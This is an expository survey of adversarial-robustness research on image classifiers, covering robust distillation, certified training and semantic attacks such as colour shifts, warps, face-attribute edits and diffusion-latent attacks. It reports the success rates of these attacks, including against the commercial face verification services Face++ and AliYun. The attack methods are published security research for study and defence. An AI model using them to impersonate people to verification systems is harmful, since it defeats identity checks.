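In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues began with ordinary distillation on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Students of an ordinary ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, got 0% right under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The researchers then used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, which had 44.5% accuracy under that attack. A MobileNetV2, about a fifth of the size, reached 38.2% by copying this teacher, without training on any attacked images. Distilling a MobileNetV2 this way takes about 5 hours, while adversarially training one takes 41.

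The shortcut is unreliable, though, because two networks can agree on every clean image and still disagree at the points around it. A larger teacher with 56.6% accuracy under attack produced a MobileNetV2 student with only 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, a robust teacher with 28.4% produced a student with 1.3%. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) gave teacher and student the same architecture. The student was more accurate than the teacher on clean images, but it kept only 0.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.5%.

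### The loss, term by term

Goldblum and colleagues therefore attack the student during training. Write $f_T$ and $f_S$ for the class probabilities of the teacher and the student, and $\tau$ for the temperature. Their loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,f_S^{\tau}(x')\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(f_S^{\tau}(x),y\big)\Big].$$

(They put the student first in the divergence. The order here is the one Melis and colleagues use.)

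- $x'$ is the attacked image. The trainer finds it with ten steps of PGD that raise the student's cross-entropy loss on the true label.
- The divergence compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the *clean* one. The trainer can therefore compute the teacher's outputs once and store them.
- The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that result from dividing the logits by $\tau$.
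- The last term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha=1$, which removes it. In one test, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95 raised clean accuracy from 82.6% to 84.7% but cut accuracy under PGD from 50.4% to 46.3%.

With $\alpha=1$, this is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the hard label. Melis and colleagues show that, at a temperature of 1 and for a fixed attacked image, the gradient with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is

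$$f_S(x')_i - f_T(x)_i.$$

Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the student gives the attacked copy 0.6 for "cat". The gradient on the student's "cat" logit is −0.2. It reaches zero when the student also gives 0.8, which requires a gap of $\ln 4\approx1.4$ between the "cat" and "dog" logits. With a hard label, the gradient would be −0.4 and would stay below zero however large the gap became.

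A MobileNetV2 trained this way with a WideResNet teacher reached 50.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.9% for plain adversarial training. Both took 41 hours to train. In a control experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used the same loss with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher, which has no robustness, and the MobileNetV2 still reached 44.6%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher raised that to 50.2%. Most of the student's robustness therefore came from the attacks in its own training, and the robust teacher added about six points.

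The teacher does not have to be larger than the student. A ResNet-18 that copied an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 51.2%, while its teacher had 44.5%.

### Soft labels in every term

The 2019 method still uses the hard label in two places, the attack and the clean-image term. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, replaced both. Their method, RSLAD, minimizes

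$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big),$$

and the attack looks for the $x'$ in the ball that makes the second divergence largest. The temperature stays at 1. Zi and colleagues point out that TRADES already works somewhat like this, with the network acting as its own teacher.

With equal training time, a ResNet-18 student reached 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 2019 loss and 51.5% with RSLAD. Changing only the training attack gave 50.4%, and changing only the training loss gave 49.9%. Soft labels helped only when they came from a robust network. RSLAD reached 47.9% with labels softened by a fixed rule and 42.9% with soft labels from an ordinary teacher.

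Later methods also use the teacher's output on altered images. One of them, AdaAD, searches for the altered image on which teacher and student disagree most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, search for two images in the same ball. On one of them, $x'_S$, the student does badly. On the other, $x''_T$, the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct label as it is on the clean image. The search pushes the student's output on $x'_S$ and the teacher's output on $x''_T$ as far apart as it can. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on both images while looking at $x'_S$:

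$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x''_T)\,\|\,f_S(x'_S)\big)+0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x'_S)\,\|\,f_S(x'_S)\big).$$

### How much a teacher adds

Li and colleagues reran the main methods on CIFAR-10 with the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 84.8% accuracy on clean images and 54.3% under AutoAttack. They call their own method CGARD. Squeeze training, which they also used for the teacher, is a newer form of adversarial training.

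| Training method | Teacher | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.3% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | No | 82.5% | 48.0% | 80.0% | 45.1% |
| TRADES | No | 82.8% | 47.6% | 81.0% | 46.5% |
| Squeeze training | No | 83.4% | 50.0% | 80.1% | 47.1% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Yes | 83.3% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 48.7% |
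| RSLAD | Yes | 83.0% | 51.5% | 83.1% | 50.3% |
| AdaAD | Yes | 84.3% | 52.0% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| CGARD | Yes | 83.0% | 52.5% | 82.2% | 50.9% |

The best method with a teacher beats the best method without one by 2.5 points on ResNet-18 and 3.7 points on MobileNetV2. The 2019 method does no better than squeeze training on ResNet-18. CGARD leads the next-best method by about half a point, but Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so CGARD's ranking is uncertain.

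Extra training data can improve robustness more than a teacher does. A PreActResNet-18 of about the same size, trained with generated images and no teacher, reached 58.5%. The student's capacity also matters. Takahashi and colleagues distilled one teacher with 46 million parameters into students of four sizes, using an existing method that also matches the networks' internal features. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.3% for the student with 1 million parameters to 53.5% for the one with 21 million.

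### When a more robust teacher gives a weaker student

Using one of the leaderboard's best networks as the teacher often makes the student worse. Zi and colleagues saw the first clear signs of this when they trained a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers. The student's robustness rose with the size of the teacher up to a WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to imitate.

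Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested that explanation with 15 teachers and six distillation methods. The teacher's size explained little of the difference in student robustness. Four of the teachers had the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, but their students' average accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%. The table shows results for four teachers that Lee and Chung studied closely, with ResNet-18 students trained by RSLAD. For comparison, TRADES without a teacher gave 46.5%.

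| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's fall from its peak, PGD | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points | 15% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2021) | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points | 98% |

The last column is Lee and Chung's proposed explanation. They alter a training image to attack the student, then compare the teacher's output on it with the teacher's outputs on the clean image and on a version altered to attack the teacher directly. The student's altered image counts as transferable if the teacher's output on it is at least as close to the output on the teacher's attacked version as to the output on the clean image. The student's attack often barely changes the output of a very robust teacher,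 which still assigns almost all the probability to the correct label. The teacher's soft label is then nearly a hard one, and the student loses most of the benefit of having a teacher. Students of such teachers also show robust overfitting, which is why they end training well below their peak.

Lee and Chung tested the role of confidence more directly by keeping one good teacher and mixing increasing amounts of the true label into its outputs. They trained students on different halves of the data and measured how much the students' outputs varied on attacked test images. The variation grew steadily as the labels became more confident. This is better evidence than comparing teachers, which differ in many ways at once.

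To fix this, they weight each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, is zero when the teacher is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability. With the 73.7% teacher, this weighting raised the student to 50.3%, while the six earlier methods reached at most 44.9%. This recovers most of the loss, but the student trained with plain RSLAD from the 56.9% teacher is still better.

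The share of transferable images is less useful for choosing a teacher because it depends on the student. With the same teacher, the reweighting raised this share from 20% to 33%. Lee and Chung later described such indicators as symptoms of the failure and looked for a cause that exists before distillation begins.

### Training images the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the failure to particular training images. For each student architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated each network at its peak robust accuracy. They call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 5,217 were robustly unlearnable for ResNet-18, 8,979 for MobileNetV2, and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. Whether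 an image is robustly unlearnable therefore depends on the architecture as well as the image, since larger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot.

A small network can still memorize the unlearnable images if it trains long enough. Lee and Chung shuffled these images' labels and ran ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The network fitted nearly all of the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct ones. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious harm. Evidently, the network was learning nothing general from the unlearnable images.

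Their theorem describes how a teacher affects this memorization. Each artificial image contains a signal and random noise. Most images carry a signal the student can use, but a few carry one that the student, by construction, cannot detect. The theorem compares two teachers, both confident and correct on the images with a usable signal. On the rest, the "good" teacher is completely uncertain, while the "bad" teacher detects the signal and is confident.

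When the student cannot detect an image's signal, its output starts near 0.5. The good teacher's target is also 0.5, so the gradient from the formula above is close to zero. The bad teacher's target is close to 1, so a gradient of about −0.5 remains until the student fits that image's noise, which is all that is left to fit. An attacker can then exploit the memorized noise pattern on new images.

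Lee and Chung prove that the student learns the usable signal from either teacher. Over a long period of training, its robust error on new images carrying that signal goes to zero with the good teacher but ends up at about one half or more with the bad one. Standard adversarial training fails in the same way as the bad teacher, because a hard label is always fully confident. The "bad" teacher may well be the better classifier, since it uses a signal that the student cannot use.

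Because the proof assumes a two-layer network that cannot detect the second signal, it cannot show that real students fail for this reason. However, the CIFAR-10 experiments support this explanation. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, students of a confident teacher and networks trained without a teacher became less robust, while the robustness of students of an uncertain teacher stayed stable.

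This suggests choosing a teacher in advance by training one reference network with PGD, collecting the training images that it misclassifies under attack at its peak, and measuring the average entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on the attacked versions. Across 19 public teachers, the student's final robustness correlated strongly with this entropy but negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy.

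Lee and Chung also ran five distillation methods with two teachers. The confident teacher had 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The uncertain teacher had 57.7% accuracy and an average entropy of 1.882, where the maximum for ten classes is about 2.30. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% under AutoAttack, and students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.6%. Every student of the uncertain teacher did better than every student of the confident one.

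Overfitting explains only part of that difference. Under PGD, the two groups of students finished 12.5 points apart, but their peaks were about 5.8 points apart, so early stopping would have closed roughly half of the gap. The theorem is about the half that appears late in training. The rest may have other causes, since the two teachers differ in more than their uncertainty.

CGARD deliberately looks for images on which the teacher is confident, which raises the related question of whether it would work with the very confident teachers that cause the problem. Li and colleagues' results do not settle this, because they tested it with only one teacher per dataset, and the CIFAR-10 teacher was only moderately robust.

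### Students with proofs of robustness

A teacher can also help with certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. Melis and colleagues combine the distillation loss with a bound on the worst case. To compute the bound, they replace each pixel with the interval of values it may take and calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer. Minimizing this bound makes robustness easier to prove.

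At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its time limit. The student had a certified accuracy of 35.8% and a clean accuracy of 53.7%, almost 20 points below the teacher's. A similar method that uses hard labels in place of a teacher reached 35.4% certified accuracy, so the teacher added about 0.4 points and the interval bound accounts for nearly all of the certified accuracy.

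### The norm ball stays the same

In these experiments, the teacher and the student train on perturbations from the same kind of norm ball, usually $L_\infty$ at 8/255. The distillation loss compares their outputs only on the clean image and on altered copies inside that ball. A better teacher or loss can make the student more robust inside the ball, but neither adds a new kind of perturbation to its training. Certification has the same limit, because the proof covers only the ball used to compute the bound.

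Some robustness carries over to other attacks. Lee and Chung tested ResNet-18 students on six types of attack absent from their training, including larger norm-bounded changes and changes not defined by a norm. The student trained with the 2019 method had 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.3% on the unseen attacks. With entropy weighting, these figures rose to 50.4% and 27.2%. Copying the teacher more effectively inside the ball also improved accuracy outside it, but accuracy on the unseen attacks was still only about half that under AutoAttack.

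## Semantic perturbations: definition, kinds and results

Adversarially trained networks withstand some semantic perturbations fairly well but fail against others almost as badly as ordinary networks do. Much depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make.

### The definition

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced the term. Let $F(x)$ be the label a network gives to image $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the label a person gives to it. An altered image $x^*$ is a semantic adversarial example if

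$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x)\quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*)\neq F(x).$$

This definition doesn't include a distance. Norm-bounded attacks use pixel distance as a stand-in for the first condition. Semantic attacks also need a stand-in, usually a family of changes that their designers believe people ignore, and that belief has to be tested on people.

Read literally, the formula covers more than the name suggests. It includes most norm-bounded adversarial examples, since people hardly notice the change. It also includes a photograph with a garish adversarial patch in one corner, because a person can still name the main object. Hosseini and Poovendran also require the image to look smooth and natural, which rules out patches and visible pixel noise.

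Random corruptions such as blur or sensor noise may also make a network fail, but nobody chose them for that purpose. Testers use them to measure how often the network fails on a typical corruption, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

Images generated from scratch have no original whose label they could keep. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images from written instructions. Each image must match its text but be misclassified by a classifier. The broader term "unrestricted adversarial example" covers both such images and heavily altered photographs, which makes papers that use it hard to compare.

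### How far a color change moves a pixel

Hosseini and Poovendran chose color because people tend to name objects by their shape. Their attack describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is the position on the color wheel, running from 0 to 1, with red at 0, green at 1/3 and blue at 2/3. If $M$ is the largest of the pixel's three color values and $m$ the smallest, then

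$$V = M, \qquad S = \frac{M-m}{M}.$$

Value, $V$, is a rough measure of brightness, and saturation, $S$, measures how colorful the pixel is.

Shifting the hue of a pure red pixel, (255, 0, 0), by 1/3 turns it pure green, (0, 255, 0). Its HSV value stays the same, but its red and green channels each change by 255/255, about 32 times the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In $L_2$, the pixel moves by 1.41, nearly three times the usual budget for a whole CIFAR-10 image.

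The same shift turns a nearly grey pixel, (130, 126, 126), into (126, 130, 126), a change of only 4/255, which is half the budget.

A hue shift leaves $M$ and $m$ unchanged, so no color value can change by more than $M-m$, which equals $S\cdot V$. If $S\cdot V$ is at most 8/255 at every pixel, the attacker can shift the hue by any amount without leaving the norm ball. For a pixel of medium brightness, this requires a saturation below about 6%. For a pure red pixel, however, the 8/255 limit allows a hue shift of only about 0.005, or 2 degrees on a 360-degree wheel.

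A photograph of a wolf in fog may therefore stay inside the ball under any hue shift, while a photograph of a parrot leaves it after a small shift. "Semantic" describes the kind of change the attacker makes, but whether the image stays inside the ball depends on how large that change is in pixel values. Adversarial training covers the recolored wolf, at least in principle, but not the recolored parrot.

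### The color-shift experiment

The attack adds one number, $\delta_H$, to every pixel's hue and another, $\delta_S$, to every pixel's saturation. Hue wraps around at 1, and the attack clips saturation to the range from 0 to 1. All pixels share the same two numbers because changing each pixel's color separately would produce visible noise.

On each of up to 1,000 trials, the attack draws a random hue shift from the full color wheel and a random saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens steadily. It stops at the first image that changes the network's prediction. The first trial changes only the hue, while the last ones can remove an image's color or greatly exaggerate it. The attack never uses a gradient, so gradient masking would not protect a network against it.

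Hosseini and Poovendran tested three networks on CIFAR-10: an ordinary VGG16 (a convolutional network), the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a VGG16 trained on both original and randomly color-shifted images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under color shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on color shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

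(Their introduction gives 8.6% for the adversarially trained network, a difference too small to matter.)

The attack succeeded on about 94% of the images that the ordinary network had classified correctly and about 90% of those that the adversarially trained network had. In Mądry and colleagues' own tests, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%. Under the semantic attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

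Most of the attack's success comes from trying many random shifts. A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on just over 14% of images. But if a random shift had only a 0.3% chance of fooling the network on some image, an attack with 1,000 trials would still succeed on that image about 95% of the time, since $1-0.997^{1000}\approx0.95$.

The later trials also use larger saturation shifts, which Hosseini and Poovendran acknowledge make images look less natural. The search limits the shifts only by trying smaller ones first, so some of the successful images may be grey or unnaturally vivid.

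When the attack had to make the ordinary VGG16 predict a particular wrong class, it succeeded 35.4% of the time. For an average image, it could reach about three of the nine wrong classes, which is a lot for a search over two numbers.

The last row of the table shows that recolored images usually still contain enough information for a network to recognize them. A VGG16 trained on such images still classifies more than two-thirds of them correctly after the search. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that the network has probably learned nothing about other kinds of semantic change.

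### Color functions and spatial warps

A uniform hue shift is a crude tool. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose a whole function $f$ that maps every color to a new color:

$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

Each $x_i$ is the color of one pixel. Pixels of the same color always get the same new color, which mostly preserves edges and shading. The attack, ReColorAdv, stores $f$ as a grid of points in color space and interpolates the colors between them. It adjusts the grid points by gradient descent on a loss that compares logits, like the one Carlini and Wagner used.

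Two restrictions keep the result plausible. No color may move by more than a fixed amount, and a penalty applies when $f$ moves similar colors in different directions. In RGB, the limit is 0.1 per color value, about three times the usual pixel budget. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in CIELUV, a color space where distances match perceived differences better than in RGB. Without the penalty, the attacker could recolor many pixels almost independently, because the CIELUV grid has 16,384 points and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels.

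They compared this attack with a spatial warp called StAdv, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2018. A warp moves colors around instead of changing them. Each pixel of the new image takes its color from a slightly different place in the old one, and a penalty keeps neighboring pixels moving together. Even a tiny warp can change pixel values greatly. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel.

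The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-32, a ResNet-32 adversarially trained on pixel changes of up to 8/255, and a network trained with TRADES.

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Color function (red, green, blue) | 5.9% | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Color function (CIELUV) | 3.0% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 0.0% | 30.6% | 53.6% |
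| Spatial warp | 0.9% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Color function and warp | 0.8% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| All three | 0.0% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Surprisingly, both defended networks did better against color functions, which they had not trained on, than against the pixel changes they had trained on. In red, green and blue, the TRADES network lost only about three points, although the attacker could move each color value three times as far as in training. This looks very different from the 8.4% that Hosseini and Poovendran measured. The networks differ, but the most likely reason is the limit on $f$, which stops ReColorAdv from turning red into green, even though it is more flexible than a hue shift and uses gradients.

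Warps lowered accuracy much more. They were the strongest single attack on both defended networks and cut the TRADES network's accuracy to half its accuracy under pixel changes. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that color functions and pixel attacks both alter each pixel in place, whereas a warp moves features from one pixel to another.

Combining attacks lowered accuracy further, partly because a combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels have the value 0.8. A color function that darkens the image by 10% changes both to 0.72, and a pixel attack with a budget of 0.03 then raises the first to 0.75. The pixel attack could not have done this alone because the total changes of 0.05 and 0.08 exceed its budget, and the color function could not have because it always maps equal pixels to equal values. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the combination can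 produce such additional images from any grey image that is not too dark.

They also tried converting every image to greyscale before classifying it. The resulting network was 88.3% accurate on clean images but only 4.1% accurate under the CIELUV attack, hardly better than the ordinary network. The attack can change a color's lightness as well as its hue, and greyscale conversion preserves lightness.

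Warps have less of an advantage on handwritten digits. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, trying to make it classify each digit as a chosen wrong one. They tuned every attack so that people still recognized the original digit in about 90% of the images. StAdv then succeeded 29.4% of the time and PGD 25.3%.

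In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues proposed the simplest spatial attack, which only rotates and shifts the image. It has so few settings that the attacker can try a grid of rotations and shifts. Hosseini and Poovendran object that rotated images may look wrong to people because of their black borders and tilted objects.

### Recoloring and texture

Later color attacks change different parts of an image differently to make large changes look natural. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe several in *Natural Color Fool*. ColorFool divides the image into regions and changes colors less in skies, water, plants and people, where viewers notice odd colors. ACE passes each color channel through an adjustable curve, much like a photo filter.

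Bhattad and colleagues published two attacks in 2020 that rely on trained networks. The first, cAdv, uses a network that colors greyscale photographs, guided by hints about which colors to put where. The attacker adjusts the hints until the classifier mislabels the recolored photograph. The second, tAdv, blends the texture of another image into the photograph.

Yuan and colleagues' own attack borrows its colors from real photographs. It works as follows:

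1. A segmentation network labels the regions of the image, such as car or mountain.
2. The attack picks a color scheme for each region from a library of 20 per category, which Yuan and colleagues collected from a public set of photographs.
3. It merges the schemes in proportion to the area of each region, and computes a single $3\times3$ matrix that moves the image's colors toward the mixture.
4. It tries 50 such mixtures on a substitute network and keeps the most damaging one.
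5. It adjusts the entries of the matrix slightly to do more damage, and repeats the whole procedure ten times.

Yuan and colleagues made their images with an ordinary Inception-v3, without using the target networks, and measured how well the images transferred to adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The ResNet-152 and the ResNeXt were trained on attacks against themselves, and the ResNeXt also has components that smooth out noise in its internal features. The defended Inception-v3 was trained on adversarial examples from other networks. The table gives error rates. The published "success rates" of these attacks include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so the first row is the baseline.

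| Attack | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | 32.9% | 24.3% | 14.7% |
| ACE | 36.3% | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| Bhattad and colleagues (cAdv) | 42.8% | 33.1% | 20.3% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 55.6% | 50.1% | 19.8% |
| ColorFool | 57.5% | 46.3% | 16.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 61.2% | 60.1% | 32.6% |

The results range from almost harmless to severe. ReColorAdv, which tightly limits how far a color may move, raised the ResNeXt's error rate by 4.5 points. The 2018 hue shift raised it by 30 points, even though the attacker had tuned it on a different network. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the size of the color change also seemed to matter more than the sophistication of the attack.

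Yuan and colleagues' images raised the error rate of the adversarially trained ResNeXt by 40 percentage points, about as much as they raised that of an ordinary ResNet-50 (from 7.5% to 47.7%). Adversarial training on pixel changes therefore gave the ResNeXt no visible protection against this attack. The error rate of the defended Inception-v3 rose by only 25 points. All of these are transfer attacks, and an attacker with access to the defended network could probably raise the error rate further.

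### Face attributes

Some generative networks can edit named attributes of a face in a photograph, such as by adding glasses or changing the person's apparent age. If the edit depends smoothly on a number, the attacker can tune that number by gradient descent, backpropagating through the classifier and then the editing network.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues attacked a classifier that labeled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. They used two kinds of generative network to edit 500 test photographs, changing only the attributes of the faces.

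| Editing network | Attributes the attacker could change | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Glasses | 52.0% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35.0% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14.0% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% |
| AttGAN | Five attributes | 70.4% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% |

More attributes generally made the attack stronger. The choice of editing network mattered just as much, since changing five attributes in AttGAN reduced accuracy less than changing glasses alone in a Fader Network. For comparison, Joshi and colleagues also tried ten random settings of the attributes for each photograph and kept the worst. The classifier was still right on 81–96% of the photographs with the Fader Networks in the table, but on only 32.8% with five attributes in AttGAN, so the gradient search there must often have missed errors that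 were easy to find.

Joshi and colleagues also compared their attack with pixel attacks, but the comparison means little. They let the pixel attacks change the image by up to 1.74 in $L_\infty$, the largest change their own attack had made. Pixel values must therefore have had a range of about 2, so the attacker could have replaced almost any face with almost any other. Under this limit, Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, but PGD reduced it only to 26.2%. The PGD result reflects a poor setup of PGD more than any strength of attribute attacks. Rotations and shifts reduced accuracy to 41%.

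All of these figures are for an ordinary classifier. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also tested an adversarially trained one. Its main targets were face verification systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker tries to make the system accept one person as another by using a generative network, StarGAN, to edit one of 17 attributes, mostly hair color and facial expression.

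Qiu and colleagues first tried sliding the attribute itself between its old and new setting, and this almost never worked. It fooled one verification system 0.08% of the time. They then mixed the two versions of the face inside the generative network:

$$f^* = \beta\odot f_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\odot f_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the network's internal features for the original and the edited face, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. $\beta$ has a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry, so the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers instead of one. The success rate rose to 100%.

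This makes the attack less semantic than its name suggests. Without the adversarial mixing, the edited faces fooled the systems at most 0.31% of the time, even when success with any one of the 17 edits counted. The attack fools face verification with a finely tuned pattern, not with the edit itself, such as dyed hair. The generative network confines this pattern to the parts of the face the edit affects.

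The images transfer well. Qiu and colleagues submitted them to Face++, a commercial verification service they had not queried before. At a threshold where the service wrongly accepts one pair in a thousand, 67.7% of the images passed as the target person, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack. On another service, AliYun, the figures were 36.5% and 30.0%.

To test adversarial training, Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell ten people apart, using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 86.7% on clean images, 46.7% under 20-step PGD and 10% under the attribute attack. An ordinary network scored 0% under the attribute attack. The test set was a tenth of the photographs of the ten people and evidently held only about 30 images, since the percentages match 26, 14 and 3 correct answers out of 30. The result shows that attribute attacks can get past adversarial training,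 but the sample is too small to show reliably how often they do.

### Searching the latent space of a diffusion model

Hand-picked attributes limit what an attacker can change. Since 2023, most new semantic attacks have used diffusion models. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, describe the usual procedure. An encoder compresses the photograph into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code. The attacker partly noises this code, adds a change $\delta$, and lets the diffusion model remove the noise again:

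$$x' = \text{decode}\big(\text{denoise}(z_\tau + \delta)\big).$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the latent code after $\tau$ steps of added noise. The attacker adjusts $\delta$ so that the final image fools a classifier. Because the diffusion model generates the final image from the code, a change to the code tends to appear as a slightly different texture, shape or background, with little visible noise.

The number of steps controls how much the image can change. The early stages of denoising set the layout and the late ones fill in detail, so attacks that add little noise can alter only detail. Using more steps usually makes the attack stronger, but computing the gradient requires storing every step, and many attacks stop at about a tenth of the full process. Pan and colleagues avoid the storage by making each step exactly reversible, which lets the program recompute earlier steps as needed. They also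 restrict $\delta$ to the coarse, slowly varying part of the code, which different classifiers tend to process in similar ways.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik derive such an attack from the ordinary one. They treat an adversarial example as a random draw from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; e^{-c\,\ell(x')}\; p_{\text{dis}}(x'\,|\,x).$$

The first factor is large where the classifier's loss $\ell$ for the target class is small, and $c$ sets how much the loss counts. The second is large where $x'$ resembles the original $x$. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a bell curve around the original image, the formula amounts to a standard $L_2$ attack. Because pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance, they replace the bell curve with a generative model.

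For MNIST, the attack used a small generative model for each digit, trained on moved, rotated and gently distorted copies of that digit. It succeeded on 100% of attempts against an adversarially trained network, compared with 25.3% for PGD. These figures are not directly comparable, because the attack keeps only samples that fool the network. An attacker with full access can do that, but the other attacks in the comparison did not. Transfer to an adversarially trained ResNet is a fairer test, and there the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 18.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for StAdv and 7.2% for PGD.

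For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on each photograph and attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested the resulting images on other networks. The ranges below cover three settings of $c$.

| Target network | Diffusion attack | cAdv | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 58–67% | 60.1% | 72.4% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 43–51% | 48.9% | 61.1% |
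| EfficientNet-B7, ordinary | 60–66% | 58.0% | 72.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7, adversarially trained | 38–44% | 42.9% | 50.3% |

Adversarial training reduced the diffusion attack's success rate by about 15 points on one network and 22 on the other, but the attack still succeeded on more than a third of the images. The 2022 color attack was stronger on every network, though Zhang and colleagues found that its changes were the easiest for people to spot.

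Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, query the target network instead of relying on transfer. Their attack sends partly finished images to the target during denoising and uses the returned probabilities to decide how to change the latent code. It needs neither the target's gradients nor a substitute network. With at most 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet networks to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer attack.

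In one version, the attack also steers the diffusion model toward the class that the target network currently ranks second. This lowered accuracy by another 4 to 15 points, depending on the query method, but it can add visible features of the second class to the image. Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained networks, and the strongest versions of their attack again reduced accuracy more than the transfer attacks did.

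## The argument that semantic perturbations evade both defenses

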